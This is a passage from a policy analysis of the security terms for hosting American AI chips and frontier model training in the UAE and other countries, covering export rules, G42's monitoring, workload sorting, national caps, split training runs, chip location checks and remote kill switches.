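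Arbitration in London is an advantage, since an American company would have no comparable forum for a dispute over a base agreement or an Emirati police order. But the contract binds G42 but not the Emirati state, and damages cannot undo the copying of a model. Microsoft also has commercial reasons not to accuse its partner, as its planned investment in the UAE had grown to $15.2 billion by November 2025.

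### The framework of May 2025

The governments made their own agreement when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the official text, is four short paragraphs long. Most of what people know about the deal comes from press releases and news reports:

| Term | How far it is public |
|---|---|
| A 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt | In the official text |
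| "Robust US security standards" | In the official text, which names no standard |
| Computing reserved for large US cloud companies and approved providers | In a Commerce Department press release |
| Emirati money for US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | In a White House summary, without amounts or dates |
| Closer alignment of Emirati national security rules with American ones | In a White House summary, without details |
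| Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | In press reports only |

Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* and other sources give the figure of 500,000 chips, but neither government has confirmed it. The figure is at least consistent with the size of the campus. A current Nvidia chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so 500,000 chips would use about one gigawatt.

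According to the US Department of Commerce press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and several American companies help to operate it. The two governments promise to improve "know-your-customer" checks, in which a cloud company establishes who is really renting its machines. The UAE also promises measures to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of chips, or access to them, to someone the United States has not approved.

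Both official texts describe the campus as a place for serving users in the region. The press release says that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, which matters for inference speed but hardly at all for training. However, no published term forbids a company from training a frontier model there. The texts also do not mention model weights, searches by the Emirati authorities, or what would happen to the machines in a crisis.

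The framework called for a joint working group within 30 days to implement and monitor its terms. The group held its first interagency meeting ten months later, on 26 March 2026, during the war with Iran. American officials called their commitments "ironclad". These included continued access to chips as long as the UAE could show that it was keeping them secure. The UAE repeated its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

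### The first licences, and the Saudi terms

Washington approved chips for American operators first, which suggests that it trusted them more than Emirati ones. Microsoft received licences in September 2025 under what it called "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). By Microsoft's count, the licences covered the equivalent of more than 60,000 of Nvidia's much older A100 chips, so the company would ship far fewer new ones. In October BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for Oracle and other American customers (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025)).

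G42 had to wait for its licences. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that BIS issued the October licences only after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments in the United States. The US government therefore used the licences to obtain investment as well as security.

Approval for the Emirati and Saudi companies followed in November, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each allocation is enough for a site of about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It said that BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef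 Al Otaiba, confirmed the delivery of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips.

The published American security conditions for Saudi Arabia amount to little more than this statement. The kingdom has an AI partnership with the United States, but Humain has no public equivalent of G42's security programme, and BIS has not given any Saudi company standing approval to receive chips. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data hubs would give foreign AI developers some protection from local courts, but the United States has not made that protection a published condition of its licences.

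### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips under a set of security rules and systems called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from both governments. G42 says these include physical and computer access controls, staff screening and strict procedures for authorising people. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* also lists continuous monitoring and logging. (Pax Silica is a State Department programme for securing technology supply chains, which the UAE joined in January 2026.) The controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security measures that US federal agencies choose from.

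Following the catalogue's principles doesn't show how secure the site is, because an organisation can do so while choosing weaker or stronger measures from the catalogue. G42 has not published its choices or claimed a level on the RAND scale. A company release carried by Medianet (2025) describes the environment as approved under Commerce Department guidelines but does not mention an outside inspection.

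The more original part is a monitoring system called the common operating picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it uses cryptography to track every workload and token the cluster processes, and gives American partners a live view of who is using the chips. If it works as described, it would help detect a Chinese company that rents computing through a front company in a third country. American officials could compare the records with the list of approved users and see if a supposed hospital-software firm was using thousands of chips day and night.

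The system is much less useful against theft of the weights. A technician who copies a drive does not run a workload, so the theft would not appear in these records. Other controls might catch the technician, but G42 runs those too, and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. An American developer renting chips from G42 would be relying on a company close to the Emirati security services to keep those services out. The monitoring records could also reveal when the developer was training a new model and how much computing it was using, so the developer would want to know who could read them.

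The monitoring also has a weak legal basis. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who chairs the American side of the working group, has praised the common operating picture as "a voluntary framework". In March 2026, the working group said that G42 and its partners were still exploring it. The embassy says that G42 is piloting it. A licence could make the monitoring compulsory, but the public does not know whether any licence has done so.

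### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring individual licences for the most important recipients in the UAE. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July without a period for public comment. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category in American export law, partly in return for Emirati support in the war with Iran. The UAE would normally have escaped the chip licences altogether as a member of that group. BIS kept them, and created a list of approved entities that do not need one:

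| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Expiry of approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Government agencies, including the armed forces** | No | None |
| **G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company** | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| **Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries** | No | None |
| **MGX, a state-backed investment company** | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
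| **Other companies** | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

The approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. Anthropic is not on the list, though it could apply or rent computing power from Amazon or Google. The Commerce Secretary must decide on a company's application within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

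A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. But American export law has traditionally not treated customers who rent computing over the internet as end users, so the list controls who holds the chips much better than it controls who uses them.

The rule doesn't limit the number of chips, set a security standard for the buildings that house them, or mention G42's monitoring system. Under the old arrangement, BIS could write such requirements into each licence and refuse the next one if a company broke them. Licences issued before July presumably still bind the chips they covered, but new shipments to approved entities need no licence that could carry conditions. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the security measures that Emirati companies adopted for earlier licences to shape what the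 government asks of others. The government may also have obtained private promises, but informal expectations like these are harder to enforce than licence conditions.

Another problem is that the UAE's armed forces can now buy advanced American chips without a licence, so they would not have to take over an American company's machines to run a copied model. The exemption probably makes little difference to running a single copy, which needs only a few dozen chips, but it would make large-scale use much easier.

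The two Emirati companies' approval lasts 270 days. BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep it. They could therefore remain Emirati and still be approved, though the rule clearly treats becoming American as the normal course. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company means. It could mean incorporation in Delaware, a headquarters in the United States or majority American ownership, and these would have very different effects.

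An American-incorporated G42 would have to obey American court orders wherever it kept its machines. American majority owners could appoint managers who did not answer to Sheikh Tahnoon, which would do more for security. But under either change the campus would still be in the UAE, where Emirati police could enter, the state could cut the power, and most employees would live under Emirati law.

### What changed in the autumn

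G42 appears to be taking the deadline seriously. In September its executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report. It does not appear to have agreed a sale by early December.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a second rule, which deals with the rental gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and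 social media companies use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 15,824 units. The threshold is therefore

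12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips.

A Chinese company that stayed below the limit at one data centre would have far too few chips to train a frontier model. It might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, but training a model across them would be slow and awkward. Operators that link their own data centres have to count them together towards the limit.

The new control seems to apply even to approved entities in the UAE. It belongs to the part of the export regulations on forbidden uses and users, which approval does not override under the July rule. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. A lower status could remove the UAE from Group A:5.

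The November rule loosened one control directly relevant to hosting. In January 2025 the Biden administration had created an export classification for the weights of advanced AI models, which would have required a licence to send many of them abroad. The Trump administration never enforced it, and BIS has deleted it. General bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, but the United States no longer has an export control specifically for model weights. It closely regulates the chips in Abu Dhabi but largely lets developers decide whether to put a frontier model on them.

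### The argument over the deals

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser when the deals were made, defended them with the phrase "trust but verify". He argued that current chips come in racks eight feet tall that weigh about two tons, not in a form that a smuggler could carry in a briefcase, as people imagine, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count them.

Large-scale physical smuggling from a campus that American companies help to run would be difficult to hide. A rack of GB300s holds 72 chips, so G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in a morning. Even the reported 500,000 chips would fill fewer than 7,000 racks. Counting racks could miss individual chips that someone had removed, but inspectors could check serial numbers in a random sample. BIS already stations an export control officer in the UAE.

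Counting racks, however, only establishes that the chips are still there. It would not detect a Chinese company renting them over the internet or an Emirati intelligence officer copying the model weights. BIS seems to have accepted the point about remote rental, since it wrote the November rule to control remote access.

Supporters of the deals also worry about what would happen if the United States refused. The UAE Embassy's page quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who argued in *Foreign Policy* that a Gulf AI industry built on American technology could outcompete China's across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises the American company Cisco, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners with plenty of capital and energy. Al Otaiba says his country is "not hedging" and has chosen American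 technology. The argument about capital is hard to dismiss, even though some of these people have an obvious interest in the deals. The Emirati investments are supposed to pay for American data centres too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the UAE reaffirmed this commitment in July.

Soliman's argument is better for selling chips to the Gulf than for training frontier models there. It depends on Gulf companies and their customers using American technology, which they could do with older or less sensitive models. China could benefit if the US refused to sell chips, but it would gain nothing if an American developer kept its main training run in Texas.

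Members of both parties in Congress have criticised the deals. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned in May 2025 that Chinese companies could exploit chip sales to the Gulf without a new US export rule. That complaint has been somewhat weaker since November 2026.

The Democrats' main complaint is about the UAE's financial ties to the Trump family. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale* describes how officials and companies linked to the UAE paid half a billion dollars for nearly half of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. The UAE's national security adviser backed the purchase. The report lists at least ten later decisions by the administration that benefited the UAE. MGX, the company whose applications BIS intends to favour, used World Liberty's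 digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied that the president has a conflict of interest.

The sequence of payments and decisions does not prove that one caused the other, and the war with Iran gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. But the accusation matters for security whatever the motive was, because almost all the Gulf conditions depend on the American government being willing to punish a breach. Emirati officials may reasonably doubt that the president would do so if his family would lose money in a quarrel with Abu Dhabi.

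### Compared with base agreements and data embassies

The three kinds of arrangement protect a cluster against different things:

| | Gulf terms | Status-of-forces and Nordic defence agreements | Data embassies on Estonia's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversion of chips to China** | The main subject: approved recipients, customer checks, monitoring | Little direct provision, but US forces keep custody of their own equipment | No provision |
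| **Legal compulsion** | No published protection | Some protection for US official information; companies remain under host law | Immunity from search and requisition |
| **Entry by the host's agents** | G42's access controls, with no published limit on the state | US forces can control entry to reserved areas; the position of police with a warrant is unclear | Only with the guest state's consent |
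| **Seizure** | No published promise | US forces may remove their equipment at any time; buildings belong to the host | Immunity for data and equipment |
| **Enforcement** | The US can withhold chips or lower the host's export status; Microsoft can seek arbitration against G42 | Talks between governments, with no recourse to courts | Claims between states under the treaty |
| **Termination** | The US can change the rule at once; G42's approval lapses in April 2027 | One year's notice, after an initial ten years in Norway and Sweden | Depends on the treaty |

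The published Gulf terms are overwhelmingly about preventing diversion. Every specific measure, from customer checks to token tracking, is meant to stop the chips from serving China, and none limits what the Emirati or Saudi state may do to an American cluster on its territory. This is partly because the terms rest on export law, which lets the US government decide who may receive American goods. Only an agreement with the host can take away the powers of the host's own police and courts. The unpublished parts of the framework might contain such promises, though both governments would have had good reason to publicise them.

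Base agreements do not solve the jurisdiction problem either, because they leave a company's commercial cluster under the host's law. Of the three, only the data embassy directly blocks a host's legal orders, and Estonia's covers only the Estonian state's own data. Computer Weekly reports that the Emirati company G42 now sells "digital embassies" to other governments, which keep full legal authority over their data wherever the machines are. No published term gives an American AI developer on the Abu Dhabi campus the same authority.

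The Gulf terms have a stronger means of enforcement than the other two. If the UAE broke its promises, BIS could stop chip deliveries by changing a rule. The United States could respond to a Norwegian breach of the defence agreement only by complaining or by imposing penalties that the agreement does not mention. But the threat to stop deliveries weakens as chips accumulate. If deliveries are equal every year, withholding one year's supply after *n* years deprives the host of chips equal to 1/*n* of its existing stock. That is the same amount as its stock after the first year, but only a fifth of it after the fifth. Better chips slow this decline because each year's delivery is more powerful than the last.

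The threat also deters a host from seizing a cluster much better than it deters it from secretly copying the weights. In the earlier illustration, a host that seized a cluster would certainly lose $30 billion in future chips and technical support, because nobody could miss a seizure. If it copied the weights with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, its expected loss would be only $3 billion. If the host believed that the chips already on its territory were enough to reach AGI, it might not care about later deliveries at all.

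Emirati investments in the United States give Washington somewhat more leverage. The UAE's state funds hold hundreds of billions of dollars of American assets, which a president could freeze under emergency economic powers. The new data centres that the UAE has promised to finance would add to those assets. American officials have presented this matching investment as a benefit for the economy, but it would also give the United States more to freeze if the UAE seized a campus. The threat of a freeze would deter secret copying less than seizure, for the same reason that the threat of withholding chips would.

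The United States obtained much firmer terms from the UAE on civilian nuclear power. Under a 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two activities that could give it material for a bomb. American law also requires such agreements to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends international inspections. The comparison isn't exact, because a copied model cannot be returned. The nuclear agreement also lasts only 30 years, and the UAE can ask to renegotiate it if another Middle Eastern country gets better terms. But the UAE accepted a binding limit on the most dangerous work, outside inspections and a US right to demand material and equipment back, and the published AI terms contain no comparable conditions.

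The embassy cites the nuclear agreement as evidence that the UAE can be trusted with American technology. It also points to Abu Dhabi's airport, where American customs officers inspect travellers before they fly to the United States. Both arrangements suggest that the UAE would consider hosting American inspectors permanently at the campus, or promising in a treaty not to search it. The April 2027 deadline is a good opportunity to ask for this, because G42 needs a new American decision to keep its licence-free access and the United States can still withhold most of the chips G42 wants.

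## Limiting what is placed in any one country

Base agreements, data embassies and the Gulf terms all depend partly on the host keeping its promises. A developer or the US government can also limit the damage in advance by choosing what work to send abroad and how much of it to place in any one country. Most of these limits do not depend on any promise the host could break.

### Sorting by workload

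In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) proposed that the United States and its closest allies keep the training of the most advanced models to themselves. Other partners would get "subfrontier" computing, enough to run useful AI services but not enough to compete with the best American clusters. Egan wanted the offer to be generous, because countries that cannot buy American chips may eventually buy Chinese ones. The Gulf states would still get large data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States.

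Egan would treat Britain and Australia as trusted partners for frontier work. Both belong to AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which the United States agreed to share nuclear submarine technology with Australia. That agreement is good evidence of trust. Sites in the two countries could also relieve American shortages of power and permits, though Britain would help little because sites there are slow to build and electricity is expensive. Canada ranks higher in the Carnegie model and is easier to defend, but it is not among Egan's six priority countries.

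A cluster too small to train frontier models today will not stay harmless. Egan cites research that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a host could therefore match today's best model with an eighth of the compute. Exporting only subfrontier clusters preserves an American lead of a few years at most, which is enough only if the goal is to stay ahead.

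Inference poses a more immediate risk because it needs the weights on site. Reducing delay is a weak reason to accept that risk with the largest models. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between Texas and Abu Dhabi, 13,000 kilometres each way, adds at least 130 milliseconds. Few users would notice that in an answer that takes ten seconds to write. Laws that require data to stay in the host country and a shortage of chips in the US are better reasons to serve a model from abroad.

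The line between training and inference is also becoming harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which is the same computation as answering users. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their machines between training and inference. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has "shifted decisively" to inference, but also a study in which the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. If research and inference take up most of the computing, a rule that covers only the main training run leaves most of the valuable work free to move.

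It would make more sense to sort jobs by what the host could copy while they run:

| Work on the site | What the host could copy | Suitable hosts |
|---|---|---|
| **Main training run, including reinforcement learning** | Current weights, code and data | The United States, perhaps the closest allies |
| **Research experiments** | Methods, including the failures | The same |
| **Serving the newest model** | Current weights | The same, unless the weights stay unreadable on site |
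| **Serving a model a year or more old** | Weights that rivals may already match | Most partners |
| **Running openly published models** | Nothing secret from the developer | Any partner that keeps the chips from China |

A cluster that can only serve old models gives the developer less flexibility and is worth less than one that can switch to research overnight. The host's customers may also resent getting last year's model. Sorting workloads this way does not stop a host from seizing the chips and using them for its own work.

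### Caps on each country

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries into three groups and set numerical caps. The favoured group consisted of eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada and every Nordic country except Iceland. China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. All other countries, including the Gulf monarchies, were in between.

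Large companies from the United States and the listed countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, an American company had to keep at least half its AI computing power at home and obey two further limits. For a company with one million identical chips, the limits would have worked out as follows:

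| Location | Maximum share | Maximum number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| **All countries outside the United States** | 50 per cent | 500,000 |
| **All countries outside the United States and the favoured list** | 25 per cent | 250,000 |
| **Any one country outside the list** | 7 per cent | 70,000 |

At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, 70,000 chips use 140 megawatts. The company could not have filled even the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus. To put a full gigawatt there, or 500,000 chips, it would have needed

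500,000 / 0.07 ≈ 7.1 million chips

worldwide, drawing about 14 gigawatts.

The 7 per cent cap limited the share of its chips that a company could lose in one country, but not the total that a host could gain from several companies. If the eight American companies that can now ship chips to the UAE without a licence each had a million chips, each could have placed 70,000 there, for a total of 560,000, which would draw more than a gigawatt. Other buyers in a middle-group country shared a national quota, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips going to companies with universal status did not count towards it.

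The regulation set no cap for any single country on the favoured list. The company in the example could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Norway, where a power cut would then have stopped half its work. The regulation does not explain the lack of a cap, but its other conditions suggest that BIS worried mainly about chips or models reaching China. Companies with universal status had to report business ties to China, check whether staff had worked for the Chinese state and remove Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Most of the listed countries already cooperated with American export controls. BIS also needed the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make chips or the machines to produce them.

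Only one line addressed seizure by the host country. It required companies to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but did not indicate what would work against a government. A cap of 10 or 15 per cent for each ally would have dealt with that risk much better. Companies can adopt such a cap on their own, and arguably should.

The rule was stricter about model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that would rise as openly published models improved. Companies with universal status could not train such a model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries without permission. They could store its weights there, but only if a company from a listed country owned or ran the building and met detailed security standards. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to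 restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one that only lets users send questions and receive answers. For a two-terabyte model, this requirement applied to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second.

The training ban had a large gap because a company could fine-tune a controlled model anywhere its data centres were allowed, using up to 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. It could have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations in Texas, then fine-tuned it with another 2.5 × 10²⁶ in Abu Dhabi, which is more than the total needed to train the smallest model the rule covered. If reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning, some of the most valuable training could have taken place in the Gulf.

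None of this took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement, but its July 2026 rule for the UAE does not cap a company's share.

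The diplomatic complaint was fair, because a worldwide cap insulted countries where no American company planned to build. Egan also warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could push partners towards other suppliers. But the diplomatic argument is much weaker against a limit on the share of an American company's own training capacity in one country, because it would not stop that country from buying chips for itself.

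### Splitting a training run

A developer could also divide one training run between countries, so that no single country hosts all of it. The two main ways to do this protect against different risks.

In the first, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The sites then exchange the changes they have made to the weights and average them. For a trillion-parameter model, the changes come to about two terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a link that carries one terabit a second, each exchange takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange after every step, the run takes 80 per cent longer. If they exchange after every 100 steps, it takes only

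16 / (100 × 20) = 0.8 per cent

longer, though the copies drift apart in between and the model may learn slightly less from each example.

Google DeepMind has developed this approach under the name DiLoCo. In January 2025, its researchers reported that a version that sends the changes piece by piece during training cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, with similar results, in models of up to four billion parameters. In March 2026, the Covenant-72B project reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet on many separate participants' machines. In April, DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using a variant that lets the other sites continue when one fails.

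These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the largest companies also link their sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft connected a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both sites could work on the same model. Both companies had fast private networks, which are easier to build inside one country than under an ocean.

Copying the whole model to every site protects the training run well against a power cut. If one of five equal sites loses power, the other four can finish the run, and the remaining work takes 25 per cent longer. But copying leaves the model vulnerable to spies, because every host has the complete weights in its territory. It also exposes the model to tampering from any site. A host that altered the updates its cluster sends out could affect the copies everywhere else, and the developer might not notice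 a small, well-designed alteration.

The second method gives each site only some of the model's layers. The first site processes an example and sends its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections travel back the same way. A host that copied its share would have only part of a model and could not run it. The fragment might still be a useful starting point for the host's own training, and the code on its site would reveal some of the methods.

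This method needs much more communication. If the model represents each token with 16,000 two-byte numbers and each step covers 60 million tokens, the sites must send about 1.9 terabytes forward and the same amount back in every step. They cannot wait 100 steps between exchanges, because each site needs the other's results to continue. In 2025 the research company Pluralis reported compressing these messages by up to 99 per cent without slowing learning, again in much smaller models. Even if that works for frontier models, one host can stop the whole run by cutting power to its site, unless the developer keeps a second copy of that site's layers elsewhere.

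A developer should keep complete copies of the model in different countries if it mainly fears a power cut, and divide the model's layers among countries if it mainly fears theft. Dividing them between Canada and the United States would be a reasonable experiment because the links could run overland. But the finished model must be assembled at one site before anyone can use it efficiently, and that site should be in the United States. Reinforcement learning makes dividing the layers even harder, because the machines that generate attempts need frequent updates of the entire model.

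### Checking where chips are

Caps and sorting work only if the owner or the government knows where the chips are. The leading proposal for checking this remotely uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The server times the reply. If it arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres.

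A chip's location can be estimated by timing its reply to a server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the idea, found that this method would be harder to fake than GPS, and fairly cheap because it could run as software on existing chips. It is less precise than GPS, but precise enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shanghai. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could still send the reply from another machine.

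The most detailed recent assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is less favourable. It concludes that timed checks backed by physical inspections are feasible at a "non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they have shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers.

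Congress may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). As of July, it was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

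*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June for the House's defence bill, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed check, an inspection, or a written statement from an American company that it still controls the chips and can account for them. An American cloud company running a cluster in Finland could probably comply by providing such statements. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who can predict the date can hide the evidence.

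The chip makers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has publicly called the requirements for the checks "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

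Location checks would help against smuggling but would do little against a host government. If the UAE requisitioned a cluster in Abu Dhabi and left it there, the chips would still pass the checks. The checks would also not detect a spy copying the weights.

### Switching off a seized cluster

To stop a host from using a seized cluster, the owner would need a way to disable the chips remotely. American cloud companies already have a weaker form of this control. The Washington think tank IFP points out that a company running its own machines abroad can check its customers, record their use and withdraw their access, but would lose that control by selling the chips outright. However, a host government that replaced the company's local managers or reinstalled the software would take over those powers.

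A stronger switch would have to be in the chip itself. In the safer design, the chip runs only while it has a valid digital licence, which the owner's server in the United States renews at intervals. If the host cuts the link or the owner refuses a renewal, the licence expires and the chip stops. Sending a "stop" command instead would not work, because the host could disconnect the cable first.

The length of the licence limits how much a host could gain by seizing a cluster. In the earlier illustration, a seized one-gigawatt cluster gave the host $20 billion of computing, mostly in the first year. With a 30-day licence, the host would get at most about $1.6 billion before the chips stopped. A one-day licence would leave almost nothing to steal, but a licensing server fault lasting a day or two could then stop an honest host's cluster, at a cost of about $55 million a day in lost computing.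 Shorter licences are easier to justify near AGI, when a month of computing might be all the host needs.

The switch would have two technical weaknesses. First, the host would have physical possession of the chips, and the 2025 attacks on confidential computing suggest that a capable state might eventually bypass a switch that was not built to resist physical tampering. Second, anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could keep seized chips running, or could shut down every cluster at once by refusing to renew the licences, whereas a host could shut down only its own cluster.

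No American law requires such a switch, and the current bill would not change that. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The drafters had good reason to make this clear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia treats tracking and hidden controls as the same threat to foreign customers' trust, although timed checks need no hidden controls. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that the checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not what it was computing.

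A real switch would justify the customers' fear. Even a host with no intention of seizing anything would know that Washington could stop the machines during a dispute over tariffs or Greenland. If the host's hospitals and banks used the same cluster, they would lose service too. The United States could promise to use the switch only after a seizure, but the host would have to trust that promise, just as an American owner has to trust the host not to cut the power. The switch works without the host's consent, which is why it deters a dishonest host and also why an honest one objects to it.

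IFP found that many governments want American technology without becoming dependent on the United States. A visible off switch could lead some of them to buy less capable chips that no foreign government can turn off. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported the trade association's warning that hasty security requirements risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The association has a commercial interest in saying so, but its warning is much more convincing about an off switch than about a location check.

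A narrower design would avoid much of the conflict. The developer could fit the switch only to the machines it uses for its own training, tell the host about it before construction, and run local services on ordinary chips. If the licences expired, the host would lose nothing it had been using, and the US government would have no control over the computing used by the host's hospitals. The design would also remove most of the computing the host could gain from a seizure. However, the host could still cut off the cluster's electricity, and the developer would have to order the special chips years in advance.

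## Whether a host's leverage is a danger or a safeguard

A host country that can cut a cluster's electricity has some bargaining power over the United States, however well the owner protects the chips and model weights. American critics of foreign hosting see this as a danger, while some people in allied countries see it as a reason to host, because the US government might then have to consult their governments if an American company came close to AGI.

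### The comparison with Taiwan

Brookings explains its warning about host leverage by comparing a future dependence on foreign clusters to today's dependence on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It calls the analogy "useful, if imperfect" and doubts that AI clusters will ever be as concentrated as advanced chipmaking.

Taiwan has much more leverage over the United States than any cluster host would. Its chip factories would take many years to replace, and the people who know how to run them live there. A cluster in Norway would use American chips, and most of the engineers who trained models on it would work in California. Yet Taiwan makes large concessions to Washington. In January 2026 it promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, in return for a tariff of 15 per cent instead of 20. Taiwan's need for American protection outweighs the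 leverage its chips provide, and most countries that might host a cluster would also need American protection more than they could exploit American dependence on the cluster.

A host's bargaining power grows once the owner has spent its money, because the owner can't take the buildings away. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The most a host could extract is roughly what it would cost the owner to leave. If the host of the one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster from earlier sections gradually raised taxes or electricity prices, the owner could keep the site running while it built a replacement elsewhere. Leaving would then mean abandoning buildings and power equipment worth $6 billion to $9 billion, and losing about $4 billion of revenue if the chips spent two months in transit, so the owner would concede up to $10 billion to $13 billion before leaving. A sudden power cut is a stronger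 threat, because an owner with no spare site could lose two years' revenue, or as much as $48 billion.

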